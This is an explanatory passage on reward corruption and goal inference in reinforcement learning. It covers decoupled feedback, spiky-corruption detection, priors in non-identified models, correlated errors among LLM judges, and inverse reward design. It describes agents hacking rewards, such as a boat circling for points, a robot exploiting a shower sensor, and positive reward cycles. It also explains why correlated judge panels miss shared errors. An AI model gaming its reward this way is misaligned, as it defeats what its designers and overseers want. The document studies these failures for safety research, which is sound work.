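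This would be more reassuring if errors were unrelated to what the agent does. Everitt and colleagues point out that in the boat race and the shower, the corrupt states are exactly the ones the agent prefers, which would be a remarkable coincidence if they were placed at random. This happens because an agent searching for high readings tends to find the places where an error has inflated them. The same concern leads Everitt and colleagues to quantilisation, a method from Jessica Taylor (2016) in which the agent chooses at random among many states that look good.

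They demonstrated the effect on a small grid with one corrupt tile, which had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Up to four other tiles had a true reward of 0.9. After a million steps, Q-learning averaged an observed reward of about 0.92 and a true reward between 0.01 and 0.03. Adding more of the 0.9 tiles did not steadily improve the true reward. Q-learning is a reward maximiser, so the experiment illustrates only the half of the theorem that covers reward maximisers.

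The agent's freedom to choose where it goes also explains why a few errors can do so much damage. A program that learns to classify examples from labels, some of them wrong, lacks this freedom. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) studies the case where the chance of a wrong label depends on the example, as when people mislabel blurred images more often than sharp ones. It proves that some extra error can remain however many labels the program sees, unless the program also gets clean examples or can rely on strong assumptions about the data. But this error is proportional to the amount of label noise. If a program copies labels that are wrong in 2 percent of cases, it will be wrong in 2 percent of cases too, because it cannot choose which cases it meets. An agent with two corrupt rooms in a hundred can move into one of them and stay there,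 receiving a wrong reward at every step.

Everitt and colleagues' theorems also stop applying once we know enough about the errors. If the agent knows exactly how the observed reward depends on the true one, the designers can use that relation to define an uncorrupted reward. For example, a learner that knew its teacher reversed her verdict in every sacrifice position could undo the reversal.

A bound on the size of the errors would also help. If no reading is off by more than ε, a policy that is best by the observed reward loses at most 2ε of true reward per step, because the observed reward can overstate that policy's true reward by at most ε and understate the best policy's by at most ε. Everitt and colleagues set this assumption aside because all their examples violate it. The shower, for example, gives the maximum reading for something worth little or nothing.

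*Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) makes more promising assumptions, which let an agent detect corrupt states from observed rewards alone. The paper assumes that the true reward changes gradually, so that the rewards of any two states differ by no more than the distance between them. It also assumes that corrupt readings are "spiky", meaning that they break this rule more badly than any accurate reading does. The algorithm ranks the states by how badly they break the rule, then removes them one at a time, worst first, until the next state satisfies the rule with all the states that remain. If these assumptions hold, the removed states are exactly the corrupt ones.

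One test environment was a five-by-five grid. The true reward was 10 at the goal in one corner and fell gradually to 6 at the far edges. Two other corners showed a reward of 11, although their true reward was 6. These readings stood out because the neighbouring cells showed 6 or 7. A standard learning algorithm trained on the observed rewards went straight to a false corner and averaged a true reward of 48 per episode. With the detection step added, it averaged 64, the same as an agent trained on the true rewards, though it needed 1.8 times as many episodes. It also reached 64 in a harder version with two more corrupt cells, placed so that the best route had to cross one.

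This result is consistent with the No Free Lunch theorem because the assumption excludes the mirror worlds. In the mirror of a mostly accurate grid, nearly all the readings are false, but they vary smoothly from cell to cell, so they aren't spiky.

In the board game, the assumption is probably backwards. A piece count changes little between similar positions, and so do the ratings of a teacher who relies on it. But the true value of a position can change completely when one pawn moves one square, because a sacrifice that wins in one position may only lose a piece in the other. An agent that looked for spikes would therefore miss most of the teacher's mistakes. In the rare case where she recognised a brilliant sacrifice, the agent might see a spike and discard her accurate rating as corrupt.

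Smooth errors of this kind can have an ordinary cause. A teacher who approves captures because they usually lead to wins is treating a means as the end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses what happens when a learned reward matches the long-run value of a state, which includes the rewards expected later, instead of the reward in the state itself. In its three-state example, the agent has to pass through a state with a reward of −1 to collect a prize in the next. If the prize is 100 and each round takes twelve steps on average, the best policy averages (100 − 1)/12, or 8.25 per step. The learned reward is high in the −1 state because the prize is so close. An agent that maximises the learned reward therefore stays in that state, never collects the prize, and averages a true reward of −1 per step.

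An agent that knew that the ratings reflected prospects and how the states were connected could recover the true reward by subtracting the value of what comes next. The agent in the example fails because it has the wrong error model. The learner in the board game has the right error model among its hypotheses but still can't tell whether it applies.

### What a prior can and cannot do

This difficulty is familiar in statistics. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) gives an example with random errors whose rates depend only on the true label. If the rates are unknown and nothing further is assumed, different combinations of error rates and true distributions can produce the same observed data. Suppose, for example, we know only that a teacher approved 45 percent of a learner's moves. She may have made no mistakes, in which case 45 percent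 of the moves were good, or half may have been good, with the teacher rejecting 20 percent of the good moves and approving 10 percent of the bad ones.

Bayesian updating still gives an answer in such cases, because the prior determines which hypothesis is more probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* treats this as a legitimate use of priors. It is easy to invent hypotheses that make any given evidence certain. Most are absurd, but only a low prior can count against them, because their likelihoods are already at the maximum. One such hypothesis is that the teacher wants losses and gets every rating wrong.

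A prior like this can be based on evidence. People who teach chess nearly always want their pupils to win, and beginners are well known for counting pieces. A designer who builds these facts into the learner has good reason to favour "wants wins, misjudges sacrifices" over "wants captures", perhaps by a wide margin. The learner will then play the sacrifices, which is correct if the designer is right about the teacher.

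The designer can't get such a prior from logic alone. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap and the economist John Maynard Keynes tried to derive priors from the logical form of hypotheses, giving equal probability to those with similar form. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most logicians now think the project failed, because a reasonable prior has to depend on what a hypothesis claims about the world. So someone has to know something about teachers before the learner sees its first rating.

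A mistake in that knowledge can be permanent. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, shows that a Bayesian can always analyse a model of this type by starting from a proper prior (one whose probabilities sum to one), but that for some quantities the distribution after seeing the data is identical to the distribution before. In the board game, the odds between the two surviving hypotheses are such a quantity. Gustafson, in *Bayesian inference in partially identified models*, explains that even unlimited data leave a set of values that all fit, with a probability distribution over that set. The ratings determine which hypotheses belong to the set, but the relative weights of "wants captures" and "wants wins, misjudges sacrifices" come from the prior.

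People who start with different priors usually come to agree as evidence accumulates. *Estimation Under Ambiguity* observes that this fails in models where the data fit a whole set of values, so a badly chosen prior is a greater concern in those models. It proposes considering a range of priors near the preferred one and choosing the decision whose worst result across that range is least bad. This protects against modest mistakes in the prior, but the data still can't show which prior in the range is right.

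Suppose two learners have both ruled out random slips. The first thinks it nine times as likely that the teacher wants wins but misjudges sacrifices as that she wants captures, and the second has the opposite odds. After ten approvals of captures, or ten thousand, the first is still 90 percent sure that the goal is to win, and the second still gives this a probability of 10 percent, though both have updated correctly. Four observations that were each nine times as likely if she wants wins would raise these probabilities to 99.998 percent and 99.86 percent respectively. Her ratings cannot provide such observations, because both hypotheses predict the same rating for every move.

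## Extra evidence that makes the goal recoverable

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only by visiting it, so nothing the house robot sees in the kitchen can contradict the false reading it got in the shower. The robot returns to the shower because of that reading and gets the same reading again.

Everitt and colleagues call a state self-observing when the agent can check its value only by being in it. Their remedy is decoupled feedback, which gives the agent information about one state while it is in another. For instance, while in the kitchen, the robot could ask a person whether standing in the shower is useful.

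### Two rooms, four possibilities

With decoupled feedback, an agent in state s sees a randomly chosen state s′ and an observed reward for s′. The reward is blank if the agent can't find out about s′ from s. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which the agent only gets a reward for s itself. In a corrupt state, the agent may see wrong rewards for any state. In all other states, the rewards it sees are either true or blank.

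The smallest example that Everitt and colleagues give has two states, which we can picture as rooms A and B, each worth 0 or 1. The agent knows that at most one room is corrupt. With ordinary feedback, it reads 0 for A while in A, and 1 for B while in B. With decoupled feedback, it reads 0 for A and 1 for B in both rooms. Each possible pair of true rewards then requires certain rooms to be corrupt:

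| True rewards of A and B | Corrupt rooms, ordinary feedback | Corrupt rooms, decoupled feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | B | A and B |
| 0 and 1 | none | none |
| 1 and 1 | A | A and B |
| 1 and 0 | A and B | A and B |

Since at most one room is corrupt, ordinary feedback rules out only the last row. Decoupled feedback rules out every row except the second, so the agent knows the true rewards.

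### Safe states and majority votes

The general theorem applies when the agent can get from any state to any other and at most q of the risky states are corrupt. The agent can then learn the true reward of every state in a finite expected time, provided that each state meets at least one of these conditions:

- The agent can observe the state's reward from a safe state, where the designers have ruled out errors.
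- The agent can observe the state's reward from more than 2q states.

In the proof, a reward observed from a safe state is true by assumption. If the agent observes a reward from 2q + 1 states, at most q of those observations are wrong, so at least q + 1 are right. The right ones all agree, so a majority vote gives the true reward. The agent only has to visit enough states and wait in each until the reward it needs comes up.

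Suppose each of the ten rooms from the previous section, two of which had faulty meters, now has a screen that shows the reward of one randomly chosen room at every step. If at most two screens are faulty, the agent needs to consult five rooms so that most of the screens it sees are correct. Seeing all ten rewards takes about 29 steps per room on average, or about 150 steps for all five rooms. If a room is worth 0.1 but its own screen shows its reward as 1.0, at least three of the five screens will show the correct value of 0.1.

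Everitt and colleagues' own bound on the learning time is much looser, because it covers an agent that moves at random. It equals 4D|A|²ᴰ|S|³, where |A| is the number of actions, |S| the number of states, and D the expected number of steps between the two states farthest apart. For the ten rooms, it is 400,000 steps.

Once the agent knows the true rewards, it faces an ordinary learning problem, which existing algorithms can solve with average regret that shrinks towards zero. The regret from the initial tour also becomes negligible when averaged over enough steps. The goal-inferring agent minimises its expected regret over all the worlds in its prior, without explicitly following this two-stage plan. If it kept losing a fixed amount per step in any of those worlds, its expected regret would eventually exceed that of the two-stage plan, so it would not be minimising expected regret. Its average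 regret therefore falls to zero in every one of those worlds. Without decoupled feedback, the same agent could lose almost all the available reward at every step.

The theorem assumes that errors depend on where the agent receives the feedback. This is natural for a broken sensor, which affects whatever the agent perceives in one spot. A teacher who undervalues sacrifices doesn't fit the assumption, because she makes the same mistake about a sacrifice wherever the learner hears her opinion. Everitt and colleagues accept that irrational behaviour and mistaken evaluations probably need other assumptions. With no assumptions, their No Free Lunch theorem still holds, because every state could be corrupt in the same way.

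They also compare kinds of feedback that might meet the two conditions. An agent that learns values from stories can hear about almost any situation from almost anywhere, so it can take a majority vote among the accounts. An agent that receives occasional careful human evaluations can get them in the laboratory, which serves as a safe state.

Watching a person is less reliable. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the agent sees only what the person does in the current state, so it learns mainly about nearby states. Everitt and colleagues construct a case with two states in which watching the person fails. In state 2, the agent always sees the person acting to stay there. The person may prefer state 2, or they may prefer state 1 and the agent's sensors misread the action. The person's actions in state 1 don't affect what happens next, so the agent can't use them to tell which explanation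 is right. An agent that assigns a higher probability to accurate sensors than to faulty ones will stay in state 2 forever, and if the sensors are faulty, it does as badly as possible.

### A verdict on the finished game

In the board game, the teacher's ratings of moves fit two explanations equally well. Either she wants captures, or she wants wins but misjudges sacrifices. Suppose she also judges finished games. She may undervalue a sacrifice when she sees it played, but she can recognise checkmate without counting pieces. The learner shows her five games that it won with fewer pieces than its opponent, and she approves of all five.

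Suppose she presses the wrong button 10 percent of the time. The five approvals have probability 0.9⁵ if she wants wins and 0.1⁵ if she wants captures, a ratio of 9⁵, or 59,049 to 1. A learner that was 50 percent sure she wants wins is now 99.998 percent sure, and one that was only 10 percent sure is now 99.98 percent sure. The two learners now agree, which no number of move ratings could have achieved.

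The verdicts also show the learner what was wrong with the earlier ratings. If the teacher wants wins, she was wrong to approve captures in sacrifice positions. The learner can discount her ratings in those positions and keep using them elsewhere.

This only works for games that the learner wins with fewer pieces than its opponent or loses with more. If it wins with more pieces, both hypotheses predict approval and the odds don't change. To win with fewer pieces, it usually has to play sacrifices, which the teacher disapproves of when they are made. A learner that always followed her ratings would therefore rarely play the games that could show they were wrong.

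The teacher might also judge finished games by counting pieces. She would then disapprove of each of the five wins with probability 0.9, just as a teacher who really wants captures would, so the two hypotheses would be tied again. The approvals count against this, but a different bias could explain them if she wants captures and approves of any win out of politeness.

Suppose the learner thinks that 1 in 100 teachers who want captures would be polite in this way. The five approvals then have a probability of about 0.0059 if she wants captures, compared with 0.59 if she wants wins. The ratio falls from 59,049 to about 100, and it would still be about 100 after fifty approved games. Once the learner allows for a bias that affects all the verdicts, the probability of that bias limits how much it can learn from them, however many there are.

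### Judges who make the same mistakes

Designers often deal with an unreliable judge by adding more judges, but the same limit applies if the judges share a bias. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, analyse this problem for people and language models that check labelled data. Suppose someone labels one response as better than another mainly because it is longer, and two checkers who also like long responses confirm the label. Yang and colleagues prove that treating such judgments as independent can make a method arbitrarily confident in a wrong label.

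Their alternative tracks the label and the bias jointly, which can matter even when the separate probabilities are the same. Suppose the label is 50 percent likely to be right and the checkers are 50 percent likely to be biased. Unbiased checkers confirm 90 percent of right labels and 10 percent of wrong ones, while biased checkers confirm 90 percent of both. If the bias is unrelated to whether the label is right, a confirmation raises the probability that the label is right to 64 percent. If the bias is present exactly when the label is wrong, a confirmation leaves that probability at 50 percent.

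Asking for a fresh label, instead of another review of the old one, can sometimes break such a tie. When shared bias made repeated reviews unreliable, tracking the two jointly reduced the expected loss (which combines wrong labels with the cost of checking) by 4.65 percent on average, compared with tracking them separately. The gain is modest, and the guarantee that the method chooses its checks optimally depends on knowing in advance how the judges err.

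Judges do share errors, at least when they are language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the third expected if they had guessed among the wrong options. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. When one model marked the others, it overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct.

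A standard formula converts this overlap into an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. The effective number of judges falls from n when ρ is 0 to 1 when ρ is 1. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.4 no panel can be worth more than 2.5 independent judges.

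*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to models that judged whether one sentence follows from another. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) applied it to models that chose the better of two responses, a judgment that developers often use as a training signal. *SynthAVE* (2026) applied it to a panel that checked labels for e-commerce data.

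| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE*: all configurations | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

When Kohli's nine judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent for independent judges of the same accuracy. The majority was right on only 72 percent of the 1,000 items, so on at least 28 percent, five or more of the nine judges were wrong and the "more than 2q" condition failed. Dawid and Skene's method, which estimates each judge's error rate from patterns of agreement, did slightly worse than a simple majority, at 70.7 percent. Many of the items were ambiguous, and Kohli took the majority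 view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of the judges' "errors" may be reasonable readings. But even on items where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 independent judges.

A panel can be accurate even if its effective number is low. On the 400 pairs of responses that Hossain and colleagues gave to both of their panels, the majority vote of the three large models was right 93 percent of the time, while that of the ten small judges was right 60 percent of the time (with ties counted as wrong). The large models made few mistakes, but they made them on the same pairs, so a second or third opinion added little.

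Judges of different kinds can still make the same errors. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so a new family helped more than a new prompt. Kohli found a much smaller difference, and the three most correlated pairs in that panel each came from two different companies. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested a larger difference in design by comparing ordinary language models with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. On Jev's most confident errors, 96 percent of the language models' verdicts matched its answer, compared with the 50 percent expected if errors were independent.

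Good average agreement with people can also hide a shared bias. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), language models that marked answers to riddles agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other. But two of these models shared about two-thirds of their errors. Each rejected 25 to 29 percent of valid answers that differed from the expected one, but only about 5 percent of answers that were simply correct. This resembles the chess teacher's mistake, because the models do well on ordinary answers and badly on good but unusual ones.

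There is less evidence about human judges. Kohli estimates that ten people are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges on the sentence tasks. The estimate assumes that the people are interchangeable and that their majority view is correct, so it would miss any mistake that most of them make. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests that working conditions could shift many raters' judgments in the same direction. It proposes a way to audit for this but doesn't measure the size of the effect.

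Measuring correlation doesn't always reveal the problem. Hossain and colleagues reversed the reference answers on a fifth of their pairs. They chose pairs where judges sensitive to the order of the responses already favored the response that the reversal would make wrong. The correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, and the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0. By that measure the panel looked more independent, but only 79 percent of the verdicts its judges most agreed on were now correct.

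They recommend checking the judges against a small set of trusted examples, about 100 in their experiments. These examples serve the same purpose as a safe state and have the same weakness. If the people who supplied the trusted answers share the judges' bias, the comparison will not reveal it.

### Assuming structure instead of adding a source

An agent with only one source of reward can sometimes recover the goal if its designers know enough about how true rewards behave. Mancuso and colleagues' method, described in the previous section, detects corrupt states by finding observed rewards that change too sharply between neighbouring states. It can also estimate the true rewards of the corrupt states.

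The method assumes that true rewards change gradually, so the true reward of a corrupt state x must lie between R(y) − d(x, y) and R(y) + d(x, y), where R(y) is the reward of an accurate state y and d is the distance between the two states. In the five-by-five grid, one corner has a false reward of 11, and the cells next to it have rewards of 7 and 6. The 7 implies that the corner's true reward is at least 6, and the 6 implies that it is at most 7. The agent replaces the 11 with the lower bound, 6, which happens to be the corner's true reward.

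Mancuso and colleagues prove that a policy that is best under these lower bounds is also best under the true rewards, as long as some best policy avoids every corrupt state. The agent succeeded on their harder grid, which violated this condition, but it needed about 2.1 times as many episodes as an agent trained on the true rewards.

The designers must supply the distance, and its scale has to match the rewards. In the grid, true rewards change by at most 1 per step. If the designers had allowed a change of 5 per step, the agent would have accepted the 11 next to a 6. If they had allowed only 0.5, the agent would have found violations between cells with accurate readings. Mancuso and colleagues leave how to learn the distance from data for later work.

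They also suggest a way to combine this kind of assumption with outside evidence. The gap between the upper and lower bounds measures how uncertain the agent still is about a state, and the sum of the gaps along its route is a limit on its regret. An agent that could ask a supervisor only a few questions could ask about the state whose answer would lower that limit the most. They did not test the idea, and it would need a supervisor whose answers are reliable in exactly the states where the ordinary readings are unreliable.

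## Reading a reward function as a message from its designer

Mancuso and colleagues' agent relied on an assumption about how true rewards vary between neighbouring states. An agent can also rely on an assumption about how its designer works. Designers usually test a reward function by watching what the agent does, then adjust the function until the behaviour looks right. The finished function is therefore good evidence of what they want in the situations they tested, but weak evidence of what they want in situations they never considered.

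*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) turned this idea into a method. In its example, an engineer, Alice, builds a robot that has to reach a target. She expects it to meet dirt paths and grass lawns, so she writes a reward function that favours short routes and penalises grass. The robot later meets lava, which Alice forgot to penalise, and drives into it. If the robot had known that Alice tested her function only on dirt and grass, it could have worked out that she might have written the same function whether or not she minded lava.

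### The probability of choosing a proxy

Each route has a list of features, such as the number of dirt, grass and lava squares it crosses. A reward function is a list of weights, one for each feature, and the reward for a route is the weighted sum of its features. Alice's true reward has weights w\*, which the robot doesn't know. Her proxy, the reward function she actually writes, has weights w̃, which it does know. M̃ is the training environment, the one she had in mind when she wrote the proxy. The method assumes that she chooses a proxy with probability

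P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × w\*·φ̃)

Here φ̃ is the average feature list of the routes a robot would take in M̃ if it followed the proxy, so w\*·φ̃ is the true reward those routes earn. β measures how good Alice is at choosing proxies. At β = 0 she picks one at random, and when β is large she almost always picks one that produces the best behaviour.

Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible goal:

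P(w\* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w\*) × exp(β × w\*·φ̃) / Z(w\*)

P(w\*) is the prior. Z(w\*), the normalising constant, adds up the exponential term over every proxy Alice could have written. The robot can't leave it out, because it differs from goal to goal. A goal that gave every route a high reward would make the exponential term large for any proxy, and dividing by Z cancels that advantage.

Z is hard to compute because there may be infinitely many proxies, and the robot has to solve a separate planning problem for each one to find the behaviour it would have produced. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. The first sums over a random sample of proxies. The second sums over routes instead of proxies, which amounts to inferring Alice's goal as if she had demonstrated the proxy's training behaviour β times.

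### A map without lava

Suppose the training map has two routes to the target, each four squares long, one all dirt and the other all grass. Alice prefers either dirt or grass, and her true goal has a penalty of 1 per square for the terrain she prefers and 2 for the other. Its penalty for lava is either 0 or 20 per square. This gives four possible goals, and the robot initially assigns each a probability of 25 percent. Alice could have written any of the four as her proxy, and β is 1. She writes the one with the smaller penalty for dirt and no penalty for lava.

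This proxy sends the robot along the dirt route. If Alice prefers dirt, that route has a true reward of −4 and the grass route has −8. Two of the four proxies lead to each route, so she picks this proxy with probability e⁻⁴/(2e⁻⁴ + 2e⁻⁸), or 0.491. If she prefers grass, the two rewards are swapped and the probability is 0.009.

| Alice's goal | Prior | Probability of her proxy | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
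| Prefers dirt, doesn't mind lava | 25% | 0.491 | 49.1% |
| Prefers dirt, lava is a disaster | 25% | 0.491 | 49.1% |
| Prefers grass, doesn't mind lava | 25% | 0.009 | 0.9% |
| Prefers grass, lava is a disaster | 25% | 0.009 | 0.9% |

The robot is now 98 percent sure that Alice prefers dirt. Her proxy explicitly sets the penalty for lava to zero, but the robot has learned nothing about lava, because that number had no effect on a map without any.

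The same reasoning applies to the board game. If a designer has seen only games without sacrifice positions when she writes a scoring rule that counts pieces, the learner can't infer from the rule whether she wants captures or wins. Inverse reward design doesn't resolve this ambiguity, but it lets the learner identify where its reward function is uninformative.

On a new map, the robot must choose either a shortcut that crosses three dirt squares and one lava square or a detour that crosses seven dirt squares. Leaving aside the two unlikely grass goals, the detour has a total penalty of 7, and the shortcut has a penalty of either 3 or 23. A robot that takes the proxy literally uses 3 for the shortcut and drives through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot compares the worst cases, 7 and 23, and takes the detour.

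A robot that minimised its expected cost would also take the detour, because the shortcut has an expected cost of 13. But if its prior had given lava only a 10 percent probability of being a disaster, that expected cost would be 5 and the robot would take the shortcut. The worst-case planner would still take the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose risk-averse planning because maximising expected reward is the same as planning with the average weights, which ignores how uncertain those weights are.

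Worst-case planning depends on what the robot compares its options with. Suppose option A is worth 10 under one possible goal and 4 under another, while option B is worth 2 and 5. The worst cases are 4 and 2, so the robot picks A. If it measures both options relative to B, then B is worth 0 under both goals and A is worth +8 or −1, so it picks B, even though the ranking of A and B under each goal hasn't changed. In a preliminary comparison, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by measuring rewards relative to average behaviour in training, probably because their training and test maps were similar. Taking the worst case separately at each step, instead of once for the whole route, helped even more.

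### Tests in Lavaland

"Inverse Reward Design" tests its method in Lavaland, a grid of coloured squares. Training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, while test maps were 5 percent lava, 66.5 percent dirt and 28.5 percent grass. The experiments compared how often a robot entered lava when it used the method and when it followed the proxy reward literally.

In the simplest version, the robot had a separate feature for each terrain. Another version modelled reward hacking with two sensors that always agreed in training. On the test maps, lava produced the same reading as the target on one sensor and the same reading as grass on the other. A proxy based on either sensor would have produced the same training behaviour, so the robot couldn't tell which sensor to rely on, and it headed for a target that both sensors identified. With this method, the robot reliably avoided lava in these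 simple versions.

In the harder versions, the robot received 50 numbers for each square and had no feature for lava. The designer intended a reward of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. When the researchers fitted a linear reward to 1,000 raw observations of known terrain, the results followed the same pattern as in the simple versions. When a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, all the methods did much worse, partly because the classifier was likely to label at least one lava square as the target.

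These results show that the inference can work when its assumptions roughly hold, but not that real designers behave as the formula assumes. No person designed a reward in the experiments, and in the simple versions the researchers picked the proxies at random. The measure counts only entries into lava, so a robot that avoided everything unfamiliar would get a perfect score. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

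### When the robot is wrong about the designer

The method requires the robot to know which situations the designer considered. If the robot wrongly believes that Alice tested her proxy on the map with the lava shortcut, it will infer that she saw the proxy send a robot through the lava and was satisfied. With β = 1, its odds that she doesn't mind lava rise to almost 9 million to 1.

The boat race in CoastRunners shows how easily this could happen, because the lagoon was part of the game from the start. An agent that assumed its designers had tried the score on the whole game would conclude that they wanted it to circle for points. It would still consider that they might want it to race only if it assumed they had ordinary races in mind when they chose the score.

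A smaller β offers some protection, because the robot then assumes Alice is a less competent designer. At β = 0.1, the same mistake about the map gives odds of only 3.6 to 1 that she doesn't mind lava. But the robot also learns less from tests she did carry out. On the original map, it would be only 60 percent sure that she prefers dirt to grass.

The hypotheses must also include the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use linear rewards and point out that if the robot saw each terrain only as a mixture of red, green and blue, probably no set of weights would represent the true reward well.

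They also admit that their model of the designer's errors is simple and leaves out systematic bias. The model accounts for what she overlooked better than for what she misjudged. If the board-game designer had watched sacrifice positions and approved of the captures, the method would treat her approval as strong evidence that she wanted captures.

One reply is that the robot can tell its reward for lava is uncertain, so it can ask about lava instead of relying on the inference alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect such questions to be essential. Asking helps when the robot knows it is uncertain, but a robot with 9-million-to-1 odds would see no reason to ask.

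Designers could also keep a record of their test environments, which is much easier than describing their own biases. But the record may include things on the map that Alice didn't notice. Another approach is to cover more situations. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has designers write a separate reward function for each of several environments, then treats each function as an observation of one common goal. The paper reports that this reduces the burden on designers and improves overall performance.

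### Reward functions that disagree

Several sources of reward information help only if the agent can combine them sensibly. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, imagine that Alice says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. A program that learns from her words is confident that she prefers toast, while one that learns from her choices is confident that she prefers cake, so at least one of them has a wrong model of Alice.

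The usual Bayesian method multiplies the likelihoods from the two sources, which can give absurd results when a model is wrong. Suppose a person's words have probability 0.98 if she wants toast, 0.02 if she wants pasta and 0.0001 if she wants cake. Her choices have the same probabilities with toast and cake swapped. Multiplying gives 0.0004 for pasta and about 0.0001 for each of the others. If all three were equally likely to begin with, the agent is now 67 percent sure she wants pasta, although her words pointed to toast and her choices to cake.

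Krasheninnikov and colleagues want the agent to become uncertain instead. Their method, multitask inverse reward design, builds a collection of possible reward functions by repeating three steps:

1. Pick a random number b between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of action sequences. Each comes from an agent pursuing the toast reward with probability b, and otherwise from an agent pursuing the cake reward.
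3. Find the single reward function that best explains the whole set, and add it to the collection.

They prove that every reward in the collection leads to behaviour whose average features are a weighted average of those produced by the two original rewards. If both originals make a robot use soap when it washes dishes, all the rewards in the collection do too. The true reward earned is also a weighted average, since the true reward is linear in the features. If pursuing one original earns a true reward of 10 and pursuing the other earns 4, pursuing any reward in the collection earns between 4 and 10. The agent therefore never does worse than it would by pursuing the worse original. But if both originals are wrong in the same way, every reward in the collection will share the mistake.

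A variant protects against some of these shared mistakes by also mixing the individual weights of the two rewards. The researchers compared the two versions in a simulated kitchen, where the agent could turn flour into pasta, or into dough and then cake or toast. No step could be undone. One reward function gave 3 for cake, the other gave 3 for toast, and both gave 1 for pasta. The agent's planner avoids destroying options the agent may need later.

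With the original method, the agent made dough, which kept both cake and toast possible. The variant also allowed for a reward that took the zero for toast from one function and the zero for cake from the other, leaving pasta as the only food worth making, so the agent kept the flour. Which choice is better depends on how far we trust the original rewards. If Alice does want cake or toast, as they indicate, making dough is useful progress. But if each reward overstates the value of the food it scores highest, the agent has made dough and can no longer make pasta.

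In another test, the toast reward was 1 and the cake reward ranged from 0.01 to 0.7. Adding the two reward functions, a common method, always led the agent to make toast. The two versions of multitask inverse reward design were the least likely to make the agent choose toast just because its reward was larger, since they compare the behaviour that the rewards produce. However, the agent sometimes did nothing.

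This partly answers the objection about wrong models of the designer, since the agent can stay uncertain without knowing which model failed, but only if the sources disagree. The evidence comes from one toy kitchen environment with known rules. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that the method could require too much computation in realistic environments, because each reward in the collection needs its own round of inference.

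### Cautious scoring in language models

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes the usual way to train a language model, in which a reward model learned from human preferences serves as a proxy for the true reward. Developers take this proxy literally and train the language model to increase the expected proxy reward, hoping that the true reward will rise with it.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) makes a related system more cautious. A language model writes N answers to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest value of

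estimated reward − λ × uncertainty

The uncertainty term is meant to be large for answers unlike those the reward model scores reliably, and λ scales the penalty. With λ = 1, an answer with an estimated reward of 8 and an uncertainty of 3 gets 5, so it loses to an answer with an estimate of 7 and an uncertainty of 0.5, which gets 6.5. This resembles the robot that avoids lava because its reward there is unreliable. But the system only penalises uncertain scores, and doesn't infer what the designers would have wanted in those cases.

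Other recent work is closer to the inference. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) proposes a Bayesian framework for verifying and refining the objectives of language models, and cites inverse reward design. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a theoretical paper about agents in general, also treats the true reward as unknown. It assumes that, given the true reward, the proxy is independent of the environment. A designer who adjusts her proxy by watching an agent in that environment would violate this assumption.

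Applying the original method directly to a language model would take a lot of compute. To work out how likely developers were to choose a particular reward model, the agent would need to know how the language model would have behaved under each alternative. In Lavaland the agent can find this out by planning a route for each proxy, but a language model could need a separate training run for each alternative.

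### Praise and punishment between people

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the designer in inverse reward design to a speaker whose choice of words makes sense only in context. If someone says that some of the apples are red, for example, we usually infer that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so.

People seem to use praise and punishment in a similar way. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) describes a student whose mentor praises him for short, clear sentences. He keeps writing them after the mentor stops reading his work, because he has treated the praise as information about good writing. A learner that wrote clearly only to earn praise would eventually stop once the praise ended.

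A learner that maximises such signals can also go wrong while the teacher is still present. Suppose someone trains a pigeon to peck a button by giving it food for each step towards it. If the pigeon only wants the food, it can step away and approach again for more. Ho and colleagues describe this as a positive reward cycle, a sequence of actions that returns the learner to where it started with a net gain in reward. The boat in the lagoon exploited such a cycle.

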